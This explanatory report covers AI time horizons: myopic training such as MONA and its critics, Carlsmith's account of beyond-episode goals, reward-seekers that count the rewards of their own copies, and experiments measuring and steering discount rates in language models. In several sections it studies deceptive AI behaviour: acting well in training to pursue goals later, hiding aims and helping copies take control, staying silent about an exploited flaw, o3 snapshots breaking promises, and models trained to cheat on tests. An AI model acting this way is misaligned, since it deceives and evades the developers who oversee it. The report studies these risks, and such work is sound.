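Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge an earlier critic, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that myopic training gains little safety and costs a lot of usefulness. One of his arguments is that developers can convert approval into an ordinary reward. Let M(t) be the approval for the action taken at step *t*, and max M(t+1) the highest approval available at the next step. The converted reward for the action is

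M(t) − δ · max M(t+1)

Over a whole episode, the approval for each later action cancels the amount subtracted a step earlier if the agent always takes the most approved action. Any other choice loses reward. An ordinary agent with a long horizon therefore does best by always taking the most approved action, as a myopic agent would. Ngo concludes that any safety comes from the approvals and that the short horizon adds none.

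Defenders of myopic training accept the algebra but see no reason to do the conversion. Approval already tells the agent which actions were good, whereas with the converted reward the algorithm has to work this out again. They also think people judge actions more reliably than they design rewards. The MONA experiments give them some further support. Developers who start from ordinary, imperfect rewards do not have Ngo's converted ones, and in the experiments, shortening the horizon was enough to remove the hacks without changing the imperfect rewards.

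Ngo's objection about usefulness is harder to answer. Suppose an agent sends an email and nobody can tell yet whether it was a good one. In ordinary training, the developer can wait for the reply before rewarding the email, but in myopic training the overseer has to guess at once. Defenders of myopic training answer that somebody has to forecast distant effects anyway, because nobody can wait a century to score an action, and that developers should not leave this to an agent they do not trust. They also hope to keep the overseer more capable than the agent by giving it AI help, for example by having two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. This approach remains unproven for the most difficult tasks.

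Training an agent on approval can also teach it to pursue a long-run aim. Ngo imagines an overseer who approves actions that should lead to collecting more berries. Land and money help with collecting berries, so the overseer approves of acquiring them, and the agent learns to accumulate power much as it would if berries were the reward. Defenders of approval-based training answer that the overseer would disapprove if they saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo replies that a developer watching ordinary training could notice the same thing and change the reward.

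Ordinary training searches for bad behaviour that nobody notices whenever that behaviour raises the reward, as when the loan model found a tone the monitor missed. MONA does not reinforce an unnoticed plan of several steps, but it does reinforce a single action that fools the overseer. *Open Problems with Myopia*, co-written by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, adapts an example of Ngo's in which an agent plans a novel full of propaganda for AI. The overseer may be persuaded by the propaganda if they read it, but cannot judge what the novel would do without reading it.

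### Short-sighted training and short-sighted agents

Both sides of this debate agree that myopic training need not produce a myopic agent. MONA removes one reason for training to teach a model long-term planning, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the model may have learned it in some other way. A model that cares about what happens next year can earn high approval today to help bring about the outcome it wants.

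*Open Problems with Myopia* examines the harder case of an agent whose own goals have δ = 0. The agent can press a button that gives it 1 now and takes 10 from the agent in the next episode. Not pressing means giving up reward now for the sake of later, and the post uses this as a stand-in for deception, in which a misaligned model behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own goals afterwards. A myopic agent should press, but it may refrain if it reasons that the agents before and after it think exactly as it does. If they all press, it gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if they all refrain, it gets 0, so refraining looks better even to an agent that cares only about its own episode.

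Uncertainty about the current step has a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button gives an agent 1 but takes 10 from every agent that exists after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past that step expects to lose more than it gains. A model unsure whether it is in training or in use might be deceptive for the same reason. An agent can also be myopic about the wrong thing. If its only goal is not to press the button, it never looks ahead and never presses.

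The post suggests building agents with a deliberately "dumb decision theory", so that they defect against copies of themselves, break bargains with other versions and never doubt what the date is. A commenter argues that current training already teaches reward-seekers, models that pursue the reward signal itself, to defect in this way if they meet such situations in training. The commenter adds that selection between whole agents could reverse this, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma experiments of Krueger and colleagues. Uncertainty about the date is harder to train away. Another commenter doubts that developers can give an AI such a specific belief, and thinks it may be about as hard as giving it the right goals.

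These are thought experiments about an agent that can reason about its own copies. They give little reason to expect trouble from a small model that rates loans, but they mean that δ = 0 would not by itself rule out deception by a very capable AI.

### Writing a time limit into the agent's goal

Developers could instead try to give the agent an impatient goal, so that it cares little about anything beyond, say, a month. If the goal is an explicit formula, as in a program that searches through possible plans, they can include the discount factor δ in it. A language model has no such formula, so developers would have to train the preference into it and then check that the model had learned it.

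One attraction is that such an agent should not want to become more patient, because it would judge the change by its present δ. Suppose δ is 0.9 per month, and a plan gives up 1 unit of reward now to gain 2 in ten months. The agent values the later reward at 0.70, less than the 1 it would give up, so it declines. If it raised δ to 0.99, it would value the later reward at 1.81 and accept. Its present δ makes accepting a net loss of 0.30, so it has a reason to leave δ alone.

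The argument depends on the kind of discounting. It works for an exponential discounter, whose later choices agree with its present plans. A hyperbolic discounter expects to abandon its plans when a quick reward comes close, so it would gain by making its later self more patient. An agent that always counts only the next 30 days would prefer to become less patient, with tomorrow's version counting only 29. A fixed end date avoids this conflict because every later version of the agent would count rewards up to the same date.

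The argument also assumes that nobody rewards the agent for changing. If people offered it better terms today for becoming patient, it might accept. An agent with δ = 0 would not care how tomorrow's version of itself changed, so it would neither seek patience nor defend its impatience. It would not care about later side effects either, so it might set up a patient helper to finish today's task, whatever the helper did next month.

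A large enough distant reward could still tempt an agent that discounts the future, whereas a hard limit gives distant rewards no weight. Farquhar and colleagues describe a training method with a hard limit, which passes reward back over a set number of steps and uses approval for everything after that.

### Long tasks against short horizons

Customers want agents that can finish long tasks, and training on final results is the easiest way to teach this. Carlsmith thinks training models to pursue long-term goals makes the goals behind scheming more likely. He includes training on short episodes that aim at long-term results, which covers MONA when the overseer approves actions for their distant effects. An agent that learns to care about those effects would have something to gain from a lasting takeover, even though its reward never depended on whether they happened.

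Short horizons are safest when each step is small and someone can check it on its own, for example by confirming that a function does what its description says. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. A project of a thousand steps then needs a thousand judgements. Letting reward flow back over a few steps would reduce that work, and a longer horizon was safe in a modified grid where blocking the camera took more boxes. But developers will rarely know how many steps the shortest hack needs.

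The usual measure of progress also favours long horizons. Ordinary training produced higher reward in the coding and loan tasks, so a company that compared methods by reward would have chosen the agent that cheated. In the coding task, a better measure would have reversed that choice, because the MONA agent wrote better programs. The commercial case for long horizons is therefore strongest where results are easy to verify, as with a mathematical proof, and weakest where the agent can influence how people judge its work.

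Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still catch and fix reward hacks before they did serious harm. They would use it where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable, or once AIs can evade monitoring or resist correction. They tested language models only on two-step tasks, so the results give little idea of how much performance a company would lose by using MONA on a project lasting weeks.

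## When learned goals reach past the end of the episode

A model might develop goals that extend past the end of the episode, even though training never directly rewards them. The reward for an hour's work today can't depend on what happens next year.

### Goals without an end date

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith describes two ways a model could come to have goals that reach past the end of the episode. Such goals may arise as a by-product of ordinary learning, or training may extend a goal's time horizon because a longer-term goal makes the model score better.

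His main example of a by-product is a model that learns to collect gold coins in a game. "Get coins in this episode" and "get coins for all time" lead to the same moves, and so earn the same reward, as long as the model doesn't know that other episodes exist or rarely has to choose between coins now and coins later. Training therefore favours neither goal. The difference matters once the model understands that it is in training, which researchers call situational awareness. A model with the all-time goal then has a reason to perform well during training, so that developers leave its goal alone and it can collect more coins later. The goal could also form after the model gains this awareness, for example, if a scientific assistant gradually became curious about the whole universe.

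Carlsmith expects such goals mainly because a goal has no time limit unless something adds one. Developers may give a model five minutes for a maths problem, but a model that has learned the goal of solving it may keep that goal after the time is up. He compares this to people who discount the future only because it is uncertain or beyond their influence.

However, training penalises a long-term goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward. Suppose the mathematics model decides that the problem is most likely to be solved if it spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve it this century. The letter earns no reward, so the update makes such letters less likely. Developers can also deliberately create situations where long-term goals conflict with reward. They could offer the coin collector 1 coin now or 10 coins after the episode, and penalise it for choosing the 10. This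 works best before the model has situational awareness. Afterwards, a model that wants coins for all time may take the 1 coin to avoid being changed, so its choice no longer reveals its goal.

It is also unclear how a model would measure time. An episode lasts a certain amount of calendar time, but a model may count clicks, tokens or simulation steps instead. Suppose training teaches an assistant to finish each task within 100 clicks, which takes a few minutes. In real use, those 100 clicks could take a week if a person waits that long to answer a question halfway through. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a time-limited goal stays within the episode only if its limit happens to match the episode's calendar length. Some goals stay within the episode without any time limit, though. For example, the goal of giving an honest answer doesn't depend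 on what the answer later causes.

A model might also start with a jumble of short-term impulses and settle on a long-term goal when it reflects on them. Some people have come to care about the distant future by reflecting on ethics. Carlsmith doubts that we can infer much about AIs from this, since many people never reflect so systematically, and others do but still choose to focus on the near term.

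### Goals that training lengthens

The other source requires a model that already understands training. Suppose a scientific assistant wants to satisfy its curiosity within each episode, and this sometimes distracts it from the work that earns reward. Training could raise the reward by replacing the curiosity with a wish to help, or by extending the curiosity over years, so that the model works hard now to protect its chance of exploring later.

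Carlsmith sees an obstacle to the second change. Training adjusts a model in tiny steps and keeps going in a direction only if each step raises the reward. If a step extends the model's curiosity from one hour to two, the model still can't expect to be free of its developers within two hours, so it has no new reason to work harder and its reward stays the same. Carlsmith compares this to slightly adjusting the connections in a man's brain to turn him from someone who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the far future. But he doesn't rule the change out, because intuitions about which paths exist are unreliable when a model has a huge number of adjustable parts, just as people were wrong to think that eyes could not have evolved gradually.

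A mixed case avoids the obstacle. A weak long-term drive might appear by accident among many others and lead the model to work a little harder for reward, and training would then gradually strengthen that drive.

The two sources of long-term goals lead to different expectations about which goals a model will have. If long-term goals appear by accident, the model has little reason to deceive its developers unless it happens to get a goal such as a desire for vast resources. If training lengthens goals because doing so raises reward, it could produce such a goal even if goals of that kind are rare. It could also produce a harmless one. Carlsmith imagines an AI that works hard for reward because it wants its developers to get pay rises. A goal that reaches past the episode makes a model patient, but whether that patience conflicts with what people want depends on what the goal is.

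### Long episodes and long-term results

Training on month-long episodes penalises a model for ignoring consequences two weeks away, but it doesn't directly train the model to care about distant galaxies in the year five trillion, Carlsmith's example of an unlimited goal.

He nevertheless expects long episodes to make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long tasks gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and learns to predict them better, and a long-term goal could draw on both skills. He also suspects that a model trained to care about a year would drop the time limit more readily than one trained to care about five minutes, but admits that he can't justify this, since "a month" is not obviously a more complicated idea than "five minutes".

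For some goals, waiting for the result takes too long. A developer who wants an AI to maximise a company's profit over a year would need ten years to run ten year-long episodes in a row. The developer could instead score each day's work by how much it seems likely to add to the year's profit, as a MONA overseer would. If the training succeeds, the model cares about the year's profit itself, and the developer has deliberately created a beyond-episode goal. But the model may learn to please whoever gives the scores. Carlsmith notes that an employee with a perceptive manager might do just as well in performance reviews by working for the company's long-term profit as by studying the manager.

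The risk in this method is that an assessor may correctly judge that a plan will make the company successful in three years but miss the harm it does to others along the way. A reward based on the actual results could count that harm. If the reward depends only on the forecast, a model that seeks profit even if it hurts people and one that seeks profit without hurting anyone may get the same score, and the developer can't tell which one the training has produced.

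### Imitation, simplicity, selection and forecasts

A language model learns from text by people who plan decades ahead. If a user asks it to run a business as a famous founder would, it may adopt the founder's ambitions as well as the founder's style. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to abandon its trained behaviour, are indirect evidence that a model can adopt a character its developers did not want, but they do not show that the character's goals last beyond the conversation.

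Simplicity might also favour long-term goals, because "collect coins" is a shorter rule than "collect coins until midnight". Training often seems to favour one general rule over several narrow ones. A model could learn separately to write poems on request and to answer questions on request, but the single rule "do what the user asks" covers both and carries over better to new tasks. This is only weak evidence that training removes time limits from goals, and no experiment described here tests whether it does.

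Selection in an outer training loop has the best evidence, from the prisoner's dilemma experiments of Krueger and colleagues, though only in tiny agents.

An objective can also contain a forecast even if no one intends to teach a long-term goal. Suppose a programmer rates each new software feature by guessing how many users it will attract by next year. A model that learns to make the same guess will choose features for their effect on next year's user numbers, even though each episode ends when the programmer gives the rating. The approvals used in MONA also contain forecasts, but the experiments did not test whether the later results had become a goal for the agents.

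An agent can even act for the long term without any long-term goal. If someone offers the coin collector coins today in return for arranging a payment for tomorrow, it will arrange the payment to get today's coins. Patient behaviour is therefore weak evidence of patience when someone else rewards it immediately.

### Whether models pursue reward at all

An agent's goal could also be reward itself, and much of the recent debate about AI horizons concerns such reward-seekers. One objection is that reward shapes a model's habits without becoming the model's goal. In the maze example, REINFORCE raised the score for turning left, and nothing in the agent referred to reward. In another experiment, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. If a language model is only a collection of such habits, it makes no sense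 to ask how far into the future it values reward.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, accept that a model can earn high reward without any concept of reward. But they expect capable models to learn to work out what the grader (the process that scores their answers) rewards, because this strategy works on almost any task. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does this looks the same as one that does what they want.

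To distinguish a fixed habit from reward-seeking, the researchers changed what two copies of the same model believed by training them on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing a list in Python and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks. If the model has a fixed habit, both copies should write lists the same way, while if it is a reward-seeker, each copy should write them the way its documents said the grader prefers.

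The experimenters used documents because a model might disbelieve an odd claim in its prompt, or recognise a test. They gave two parties opposing preferences because models assumed that one party shared another's preference. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured one style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too.

The researchers checked the method on models with known aims. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whether a model had learned to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, though on three other sets of tasks the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. They also tested two models that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b followed the grader by a margin of 86 percentage points, up from 33 for the original. Kimi K2.5's margin rose less, from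 2 points for the original to 15 for the cheating version.

Højmark and colleagues then examined four snapshots of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, taken during training and before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew over training, while its preferences between the other parties changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

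They found a larger effect in a test of honesty, where a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then could finish its task only by using it. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and a leadership that demanded honesty, and the other copy's documents described the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

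| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference in promise-breaking between the two beliefs grew from 16 points to 78. Both early copies broke the promise much less often than the early snapshot had before reading any documents, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. A second test, which tempted the models to falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

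A fixed habit can't easily explain these results, since the copies had the same training history and task and differed only in what they had read about the grader. A habit of doing whatever the grader seems to want might still explain them, but it would lead to the same broken promises and matter for control in much the same way.

However, the experiments do not measure patience. A model that values reward for its own sake and a model that pleases the grader to protect a long-term aim would both score as reward-seekers. The tasks were also short, and the trend comes from one training run. The documents described what the grader preferred but not when it would give rewards. An experimenter could perhaps adapt the method by writing documents in which the grader gives a small reward immediately and someone else gives a larger one years later, and varying the delay.

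### What a model counts as its own reward

A reward-seeker needs some notion of which reward is its own. An on-episode reward-seeker cares only about reward in the current episode, while a beyond-episode reward-seeker also cares about reward that other copies of the model receive. These copies run on the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

Suppose a developer gives a model a reward of 1 for honestly reporting a flaw that it exploited in an earlier task. The report will lead the developer to fix the flaw, and exploiting it would have earned each of 100 later copies an extra 0.1. An on-episode reward-seeker reports the flaw because it cares only about its reward in the current episode. A beyond-episode reward-seeker also counts the later copies' reward, so it stays silent rather than give up 10 to gain 1. The on-episode kind is easier to catch because it doesn't care whether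 the developers keep using the model, while the beyond-episode kind has a reason to hide its aims and help other copies take control.

Some evidence suggests that a reward-seeking model might value reward beyond its current episode. Most writing about AI treats all copies of a model as one individual, and developers often train a model to have one consistent character. A model that then learns to seek reward might count every copy's reward as its own. In one experiment, researchers deliberately trained a model to cheat for reward, then asked it to help build a detector for cheating. It reasoned about making the detector weaker, although nobody was going to use the detector on that episode. However, a model trained to cheat is poor evidence about ordinary models.

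If training episodes never affect one another, the wider notion doesn't lower reward, so training doesn't push against it. When episodes do affect one another, the wider notion can lead a model to give up some of its own reward for another copy, as in the example of the report. The same happens when several copies work on one code project and each is rewarded for its own part, because time spent helping another copy lowers the helper's score. Developers have good reasons to train models together like this, so pressure towards the narrower notion may grow.

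A beyond-episode reward-seeker might avoid that pressure by acting like an on-episode one during training. This is harder than it would be for a model that wants paperclips, which has nothing to gain during training and can wait. Chances to help other copies earn reward come up constantly, and each time the reward-seeker takes one, training can weaken its wider aim. The two aims are also so similar that a small change could turn either into the other. For instance, a model could widen its notion of reward during use by reading notes left by other copies. Developers also tend to reject models that openly misbehave, which favours models with a reason to avoid notice.

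A tentative estimate from 2026 gives a near-future reward-seeker a 55% chance of being the on-episode kind, a 25% chance of being a beyond-episode reward-seeker that protects its aims during training, and a 20% chance of being a beyond-episode one that doesn't. These figures are judgements rather than direct measurements. They assume that near-future models will be bad at protecting their aims and that a model's idea of itself is easy to change. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes expressed concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identified with the single conversation.

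An on-episode reward-seeker can still have a long horizon if it believes its episode is long. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as all the actions that share a reward, so a model might regard months of work inside a company as one episode. That would give it far more time to take control than a single coding task. Developers could encourage this belief unintentionally by continuing to train a model while it works and rewarding each action for its contribution to the whole project.

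A model could also care about less than a full episode. Redwood Research describes one that cares only about the return on its current action. If the only reward comes at the end and developers don't discount it, this model behaves like an on-episode reward-seeker. If rewards arrive along the way, the model ignores those already received when it chooses each action, though under exponential discounting its choices at different steps don't conflict. Redwood thinks such a model might find it harder to take control, because no single action could achieve much and the model at each step would have to trust itself at other steps to share the gains. But Redwood doesn't find this very reassuring, because once the model fully controlled the reward, it could give its other actions their share while giving up almost nothing.

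### Reward that arrives years later

A reward-seeker could care about the reward of all its copies and still care only about this week. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that many reward-seekers would not care what happens years from now, because their performance in training only ever depended on quicker consequences.

| Whose reward counts | Only reward that arrives soon | Reward whenever it arrives |
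|---|---|---|
| This episode's | Tries to score well on the present task | Might also work for someone who will reward this episode's actions years later |
| Every copy's | Helps copies that are running now | Has a stake in how people treat copies for years to come |

An agent that seeks reward beyond the end of the episode but cares only about the near future in calendar time would have little reason to protect its goals, since most of the benefit would come later than that.

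A model that seeks reward after the episode ends might be influenced by people or AIs that have no control over its training. Redwood Research worries that another AI, or a person trying to seize power, could promise such a model a later reward in return for help now. Giving reward takes almost no resources, so whoever won could easily keep the promise. Even without an offer, the model might start helping if it expected the eventual winner to reward those who had helped. Redwood calls this last possibility plausible but quite uncertain.

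How much such a promise influences a model depends heavily on the discount factor. Suppose a model can earn a reward of 1 for doing its job today, or help a rival who promises it 10 in five years and has a 50% chance of being able to deliver. At δ = 0.999 per day, the promise is worth 10 × 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.8, so the model does its job. At δ = 0.9999 it is worth about 4.2, so the model helps the rival. If the developers instead make the late promise and the rival offers 1 today, the same patience keeps the model on the developers' side. Patience can therefore favour either side, depending on whom the model expects to be able to deliver the later reward.

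Redwood Research proposes training models to respond only to rewards from their developers, and checking their reasoning for signs that they are considering rewards from anyone else. Developers might want to use late rewards themselves, for example to reward safety research according to how well it held up two years later. Redwood suggests replacing the long wait with a chain of short-term forecasts of the eventual result. But it warns that any training that teaches a model to care about distant results could make it easier for others to influence with distant rewards. How models respond is still an open question, and Redwood would like to see experiments on it.

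### Whether short-term goals last

A model with long-term goals has a reason to preserve them, while a short-sighted model has little reason to defend its impatience. Redwood Research therefore thinks that if a model has even a small amount of long-term goals, they are somewhat likely to prevail over short-term ones. Using a model outside training could also make a short-term goal hard to apply. A model that has learned to seek reward may have to work out again what it wants in a setting where nobody gives rewards.

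Such a change could spread even if it happened rarely. If one run in a million adopted an ambitious long-term goal and a company started ten million runs, about ten would have it, and any of them could pass it on through notes, shared files or messages. Redwood Research points to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X after the phrase spread from post to post. The trait was temporary and had nothing to do with planning, but it showed that a chatbot can pick up a new persona during use.

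Continued training during use would counter some of this, because a model that neglected its work for a distant goal would lose reward. This training would work less well against a long-term goal that rarely interfered with the work. Redwood therefore recommends limiting the channels through which copies can influence one another and checking a model's goals repeatedly for as long as it is in use, since a test before release shows only how far ahead the model cared at the time.

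## Time preferences measured in language models

Researchers measure a language model's patience much as economists measure a person's. They offer it a choice between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later, vary the sums and delays, and look for the point where it switches to the later sum. They then fit a discount curve to these switching points.

Suppose a model takes $100 today over $105 or less in a year, but waits if the later sum is $106 or more. For this model, $100 today is worth about as much as $105.50 in a year. Its discount factor δ is then about 100/105.50, or 0.95 per year, and its discount rate is about 5.5%.

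Finding the shape of the discount curve means testing several delays. Given its one-year choice, this model should require about $131 to wait five years if it discounts exponentially, or $127.50 if it discounts hyperbolically. These amounts differ by only about $3, so at low discount rates even a five-year test can barely distinguish the two kinds of discounting.

### Interest rates implied by models' choices

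Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, used this method on 16 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They asked each model to choose for a user between $100 right away and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, the later sum ran from $101 to $120 in $1 steps. They asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half of the trials, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

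They then found the annual interest rate, from 0% to 20%, that best predicted the model's choices. A reliability score of 1 means that a single rate explains every choice. The table's five-year column applies each fitted rate to a five-year wait.

| Model | Fitted annual rate | Sum in five years worth $100 now | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | $177 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | $176 | 0.84 |
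| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | $145 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | $145 | 0.75 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | $141 | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | $140 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | $140 | 0.87 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | $134 | 0.88 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | $132 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | $131 | 0.95 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | $130 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | $128 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | $128 | 0.98 |
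| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | $123 | 0.94 |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | $122 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | $121 | 0.95 |

GPT-5's fitted discount rate corresponds to an effective horizon of about 21 years, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to about 9 years. Newer models tended to choose more consistently, but not all of them were more patient. The fitted rate fell from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus, but rose from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

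Poor arithmetic does not explain the differences. When the prompt stated the user's interest rate, each of the 15 models that Fish and colleagues could still test made the right choice at least 94% of the time. They also tested six models with 36 different names for the user. The model accounted for about 98% of the variation in fitted rates, and the names had no significant effect, though a name is a very small change to a prompt.

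Gemini 3 Pro Preview was especially impatient over one month, and Fish and colleagues note that this would make sense if the model expected a cost to switching to the later option. If switching costs the equivalent of $1, a model should want at least $101 later instead of $100 now, however long the delay. That is a rate of about 12% a year for a one-month delay, but only 1% for a one-year delay. Hyperbolic discounting also produces higher rates at short delays, and Mazeika and colleagues suggested in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that language models may discount this way. A high one-month rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

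The fitted rates may largely measure what the models assume about interest rates, rather than how patient they are. The model is choosing for a user, and a good adviser would compare the later sum with what the $100 would grow to if the user invested it. An adviser who expected a 5% return would turn down $104 in a year and accept $106, however patient the adviser or the user was. Most of the fitted rates lie between about 4% and 7%, which are plausible returns on savings.

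### Choices that fit no discount curve

Smaller models choose less coherently. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026, *Sparks of Rationality*) offered models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families choices such as $11 today or $25 in a week, with delays of up to six months. They estimated how the chance of waiting changed with the length of the delay and the percentage gained by waiting. Any agent that discounts the future should want a larger gain for a longer delay. Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion weights, showed the opposite pattern. Most of the other models, including several that reasoned before answering, also failed to show the expected pattern. The clearest exception was the larger Qwen3-8B.

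The offers may have been too generous to reveal mild discounting. One set paid between 17% and 43% more for waiting two to six weeks. A model with GPT-5's fitted rate of 4.9% a year would accept all of these offers, so its choices would not show how much its required payment rises with the wait. But this doesn't explain why Qwen3-4B's pattern was reversed.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a standard 27-question test designed for people. They fitted hyperbolic curves to the answers and found discount rates *k* below 0.005 per day, three to eight times lower than the rate of about 0.013 for a human control group. At the human rate, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today, while at the models' rates it is worth at least $87. Letting the models reason before answering made a 4-billion-parameter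 model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

These models seem patient compared with people but very impatient compared with the models in EconEvals. Even a *k* one-eighth of the human value makes $100 now worth about $130 in six months, while GPT-5's fitted rate in EconEvals makes it worth about $102.50. The two studies used different models, sums and questions, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Fish and colleagues see their tests mainly as a way to rank models, and leave open whether the interest rates carry over to other settings.

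Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models understand what a deadline implies. They offered $20,000 in six months or a sum between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years, and told the model that it had to achieve its aim within a set time. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, so patient and impatient agents should both have chosen it. A version of Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year option 47–53% of the time. Its choice depended on the order of the options, and raising the larger sum made almost no difference, so the near-even split did not come from weighing the options and finding them close.

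Of the 29 other models tested, only frontier models, including Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose correctly 95–100% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so using a crude either-or rule that failed at longer deadlines.

The same small Qwen model had a stable preference when the prompt gave no deadline, and swapping the options did not change it. A stable choice is therefore weak evidence that a model has considered time. EconEvals' results are easier to interpret as preferences because the models it tested could apply a stated interest rate correctly.

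### How prompts move the preference

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, told 12 models to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented". These instructions should change a model's choices much less if its patience is a fixed trait than if it is simply following instructions. The models were then given a list of eight choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and gave the number of the first one at which they would switch to waiting.

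The switching point gave a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95, so the instruction could change it by at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, both of which reason before answering, changed by close to that much. The other ten models changed much less, and GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

The two responsive models also waited more when told to act as a finance minister and less when told to imagine living through a national disaster, but telling them they lived in Iran, Europe or the United States made no clear difference. When told to act as an AI, they made future-oriented choices. This may mean they have learned to associate AIs with patience, but it doesn't show that they are patient without an assigned role.

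The answer format probably affected the results. Mazyaki and colleagues required the models to answer with only a number, and GPT-4o's answers to the same question varied so much that its change in the wrong direction may be noise. EconEvals asked models to explain their reasoning, and a single interest rate fitted GPT-4o's choices fairly well.

The scale also limits what the experiment can detect. Someone indifferent between 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks has a discount factor (δ) of 0.95 per four weeks, or about 0.51 per year. If the highest discount factor on the scale refers to a delay of about four weeks, a model with GPT-5's fitted rate would look no more patient than one that halves the value of money every year. The small stakes also make a real preference hard to detect, because the whole reward for waiting a month may be a single cent.

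### Steering the preference from inside the model

Prompts can change a model's answers without changing how it handles time internally. Rios-Sialer and colleagues therefore also looked inside their small Qwen model. A language model processes text in layers, each passing numbers called activations to the next. The researchers copied activations from one prompt into another and checked whether the choice changed. The parts that affected the choice most were in the upper half of the network, especially in layer 24 of 36.

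The activations for different time horizons lay roughly in order, from seconds to centuries. Between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply, this information turned into a preference for the sooner or later option. The same region also held information about how reliable the model's reasoning had been so far, so it is not devoted only to patience.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell short-term from long-term answers using the activations. The probe identified a direction in which the activations differed, and the researchers added this direction to the activations while the model was running. At layer 22, a strong push towards the long term multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, and a push the other way made short-term answers more likely. In free writing, these pushes shifted the model's advice between dealing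 with urgent problems and planning strategically. Even stronger pushes made the writing worse.

Steering worked best at layers 19–22, but the probe identified the preference most accurately at layer 26, where it was right 99% of the time. Developers may therefore need to monitor a model's patience at different layers from those where they intervene.

If steering worked reliably in larger models, anyone with access to an agent's weights, including its developers, could raise or lower its patience without retraining it. The evidence so far comes from a small model choosing between written answers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call it suggestive and list tests on agents that act over many steps as future work.

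### What choices about money leave open

The models in these experiments don't receive the money and have no use for it. Their preferences about a user's $100 are therefore weak evidence of how they weigh things they might want for themselves, such as reward, continued use or keeping their goals. A model can recommend a long-term plan without being patient, and a model with a long-term goal of its own could recommend spending the money today because the user seems to want that.

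Models may also repeat what people have written about discounting. Their training text probably includes finance textbooks and psychology papers, and some of those papers contain questionnaires like the ones researchers now give to models. A model could therefore produce a reasonable discount curve by recalling how economists think people ought to choose. Researchers could make this less likely by offering unfamiliar rewards, such as computing time for a task the model is already working on.

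Choices over several steps are closer to what an agent does. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave models a job-search problem in which a worker can accept a wage offer or wait for a better one. A more patient worker should hold out longer. For example, suppose each period brings an offer of either 50 or 100 with equal chance, the worker earns nothing while waiting, and an accepted wage lasts for ever. With a discount factor of δ, taking the 50 is worth 50/(1 − δ). Waiting for the 100 is worth 50δ/[(1 − δ)(1 − δ/2)], which is larger whenever δ is above 2/3. Turning down 50 therefore implies a δ of at least 2/3.

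Cook and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to infer discount factors from the models' decisions in the job search. Those decisions fitted a consistent set of preferences less well than the models' simpler choices did, and the preferences were more fragile. The models were also harder to steer than in the simpler settings. A discount rate from a one-off question may therefore be a poor guide to how patiently the same model would behave as an agent. The job search was still hypothetical, so the models had nothing of their own to lose by waiting.

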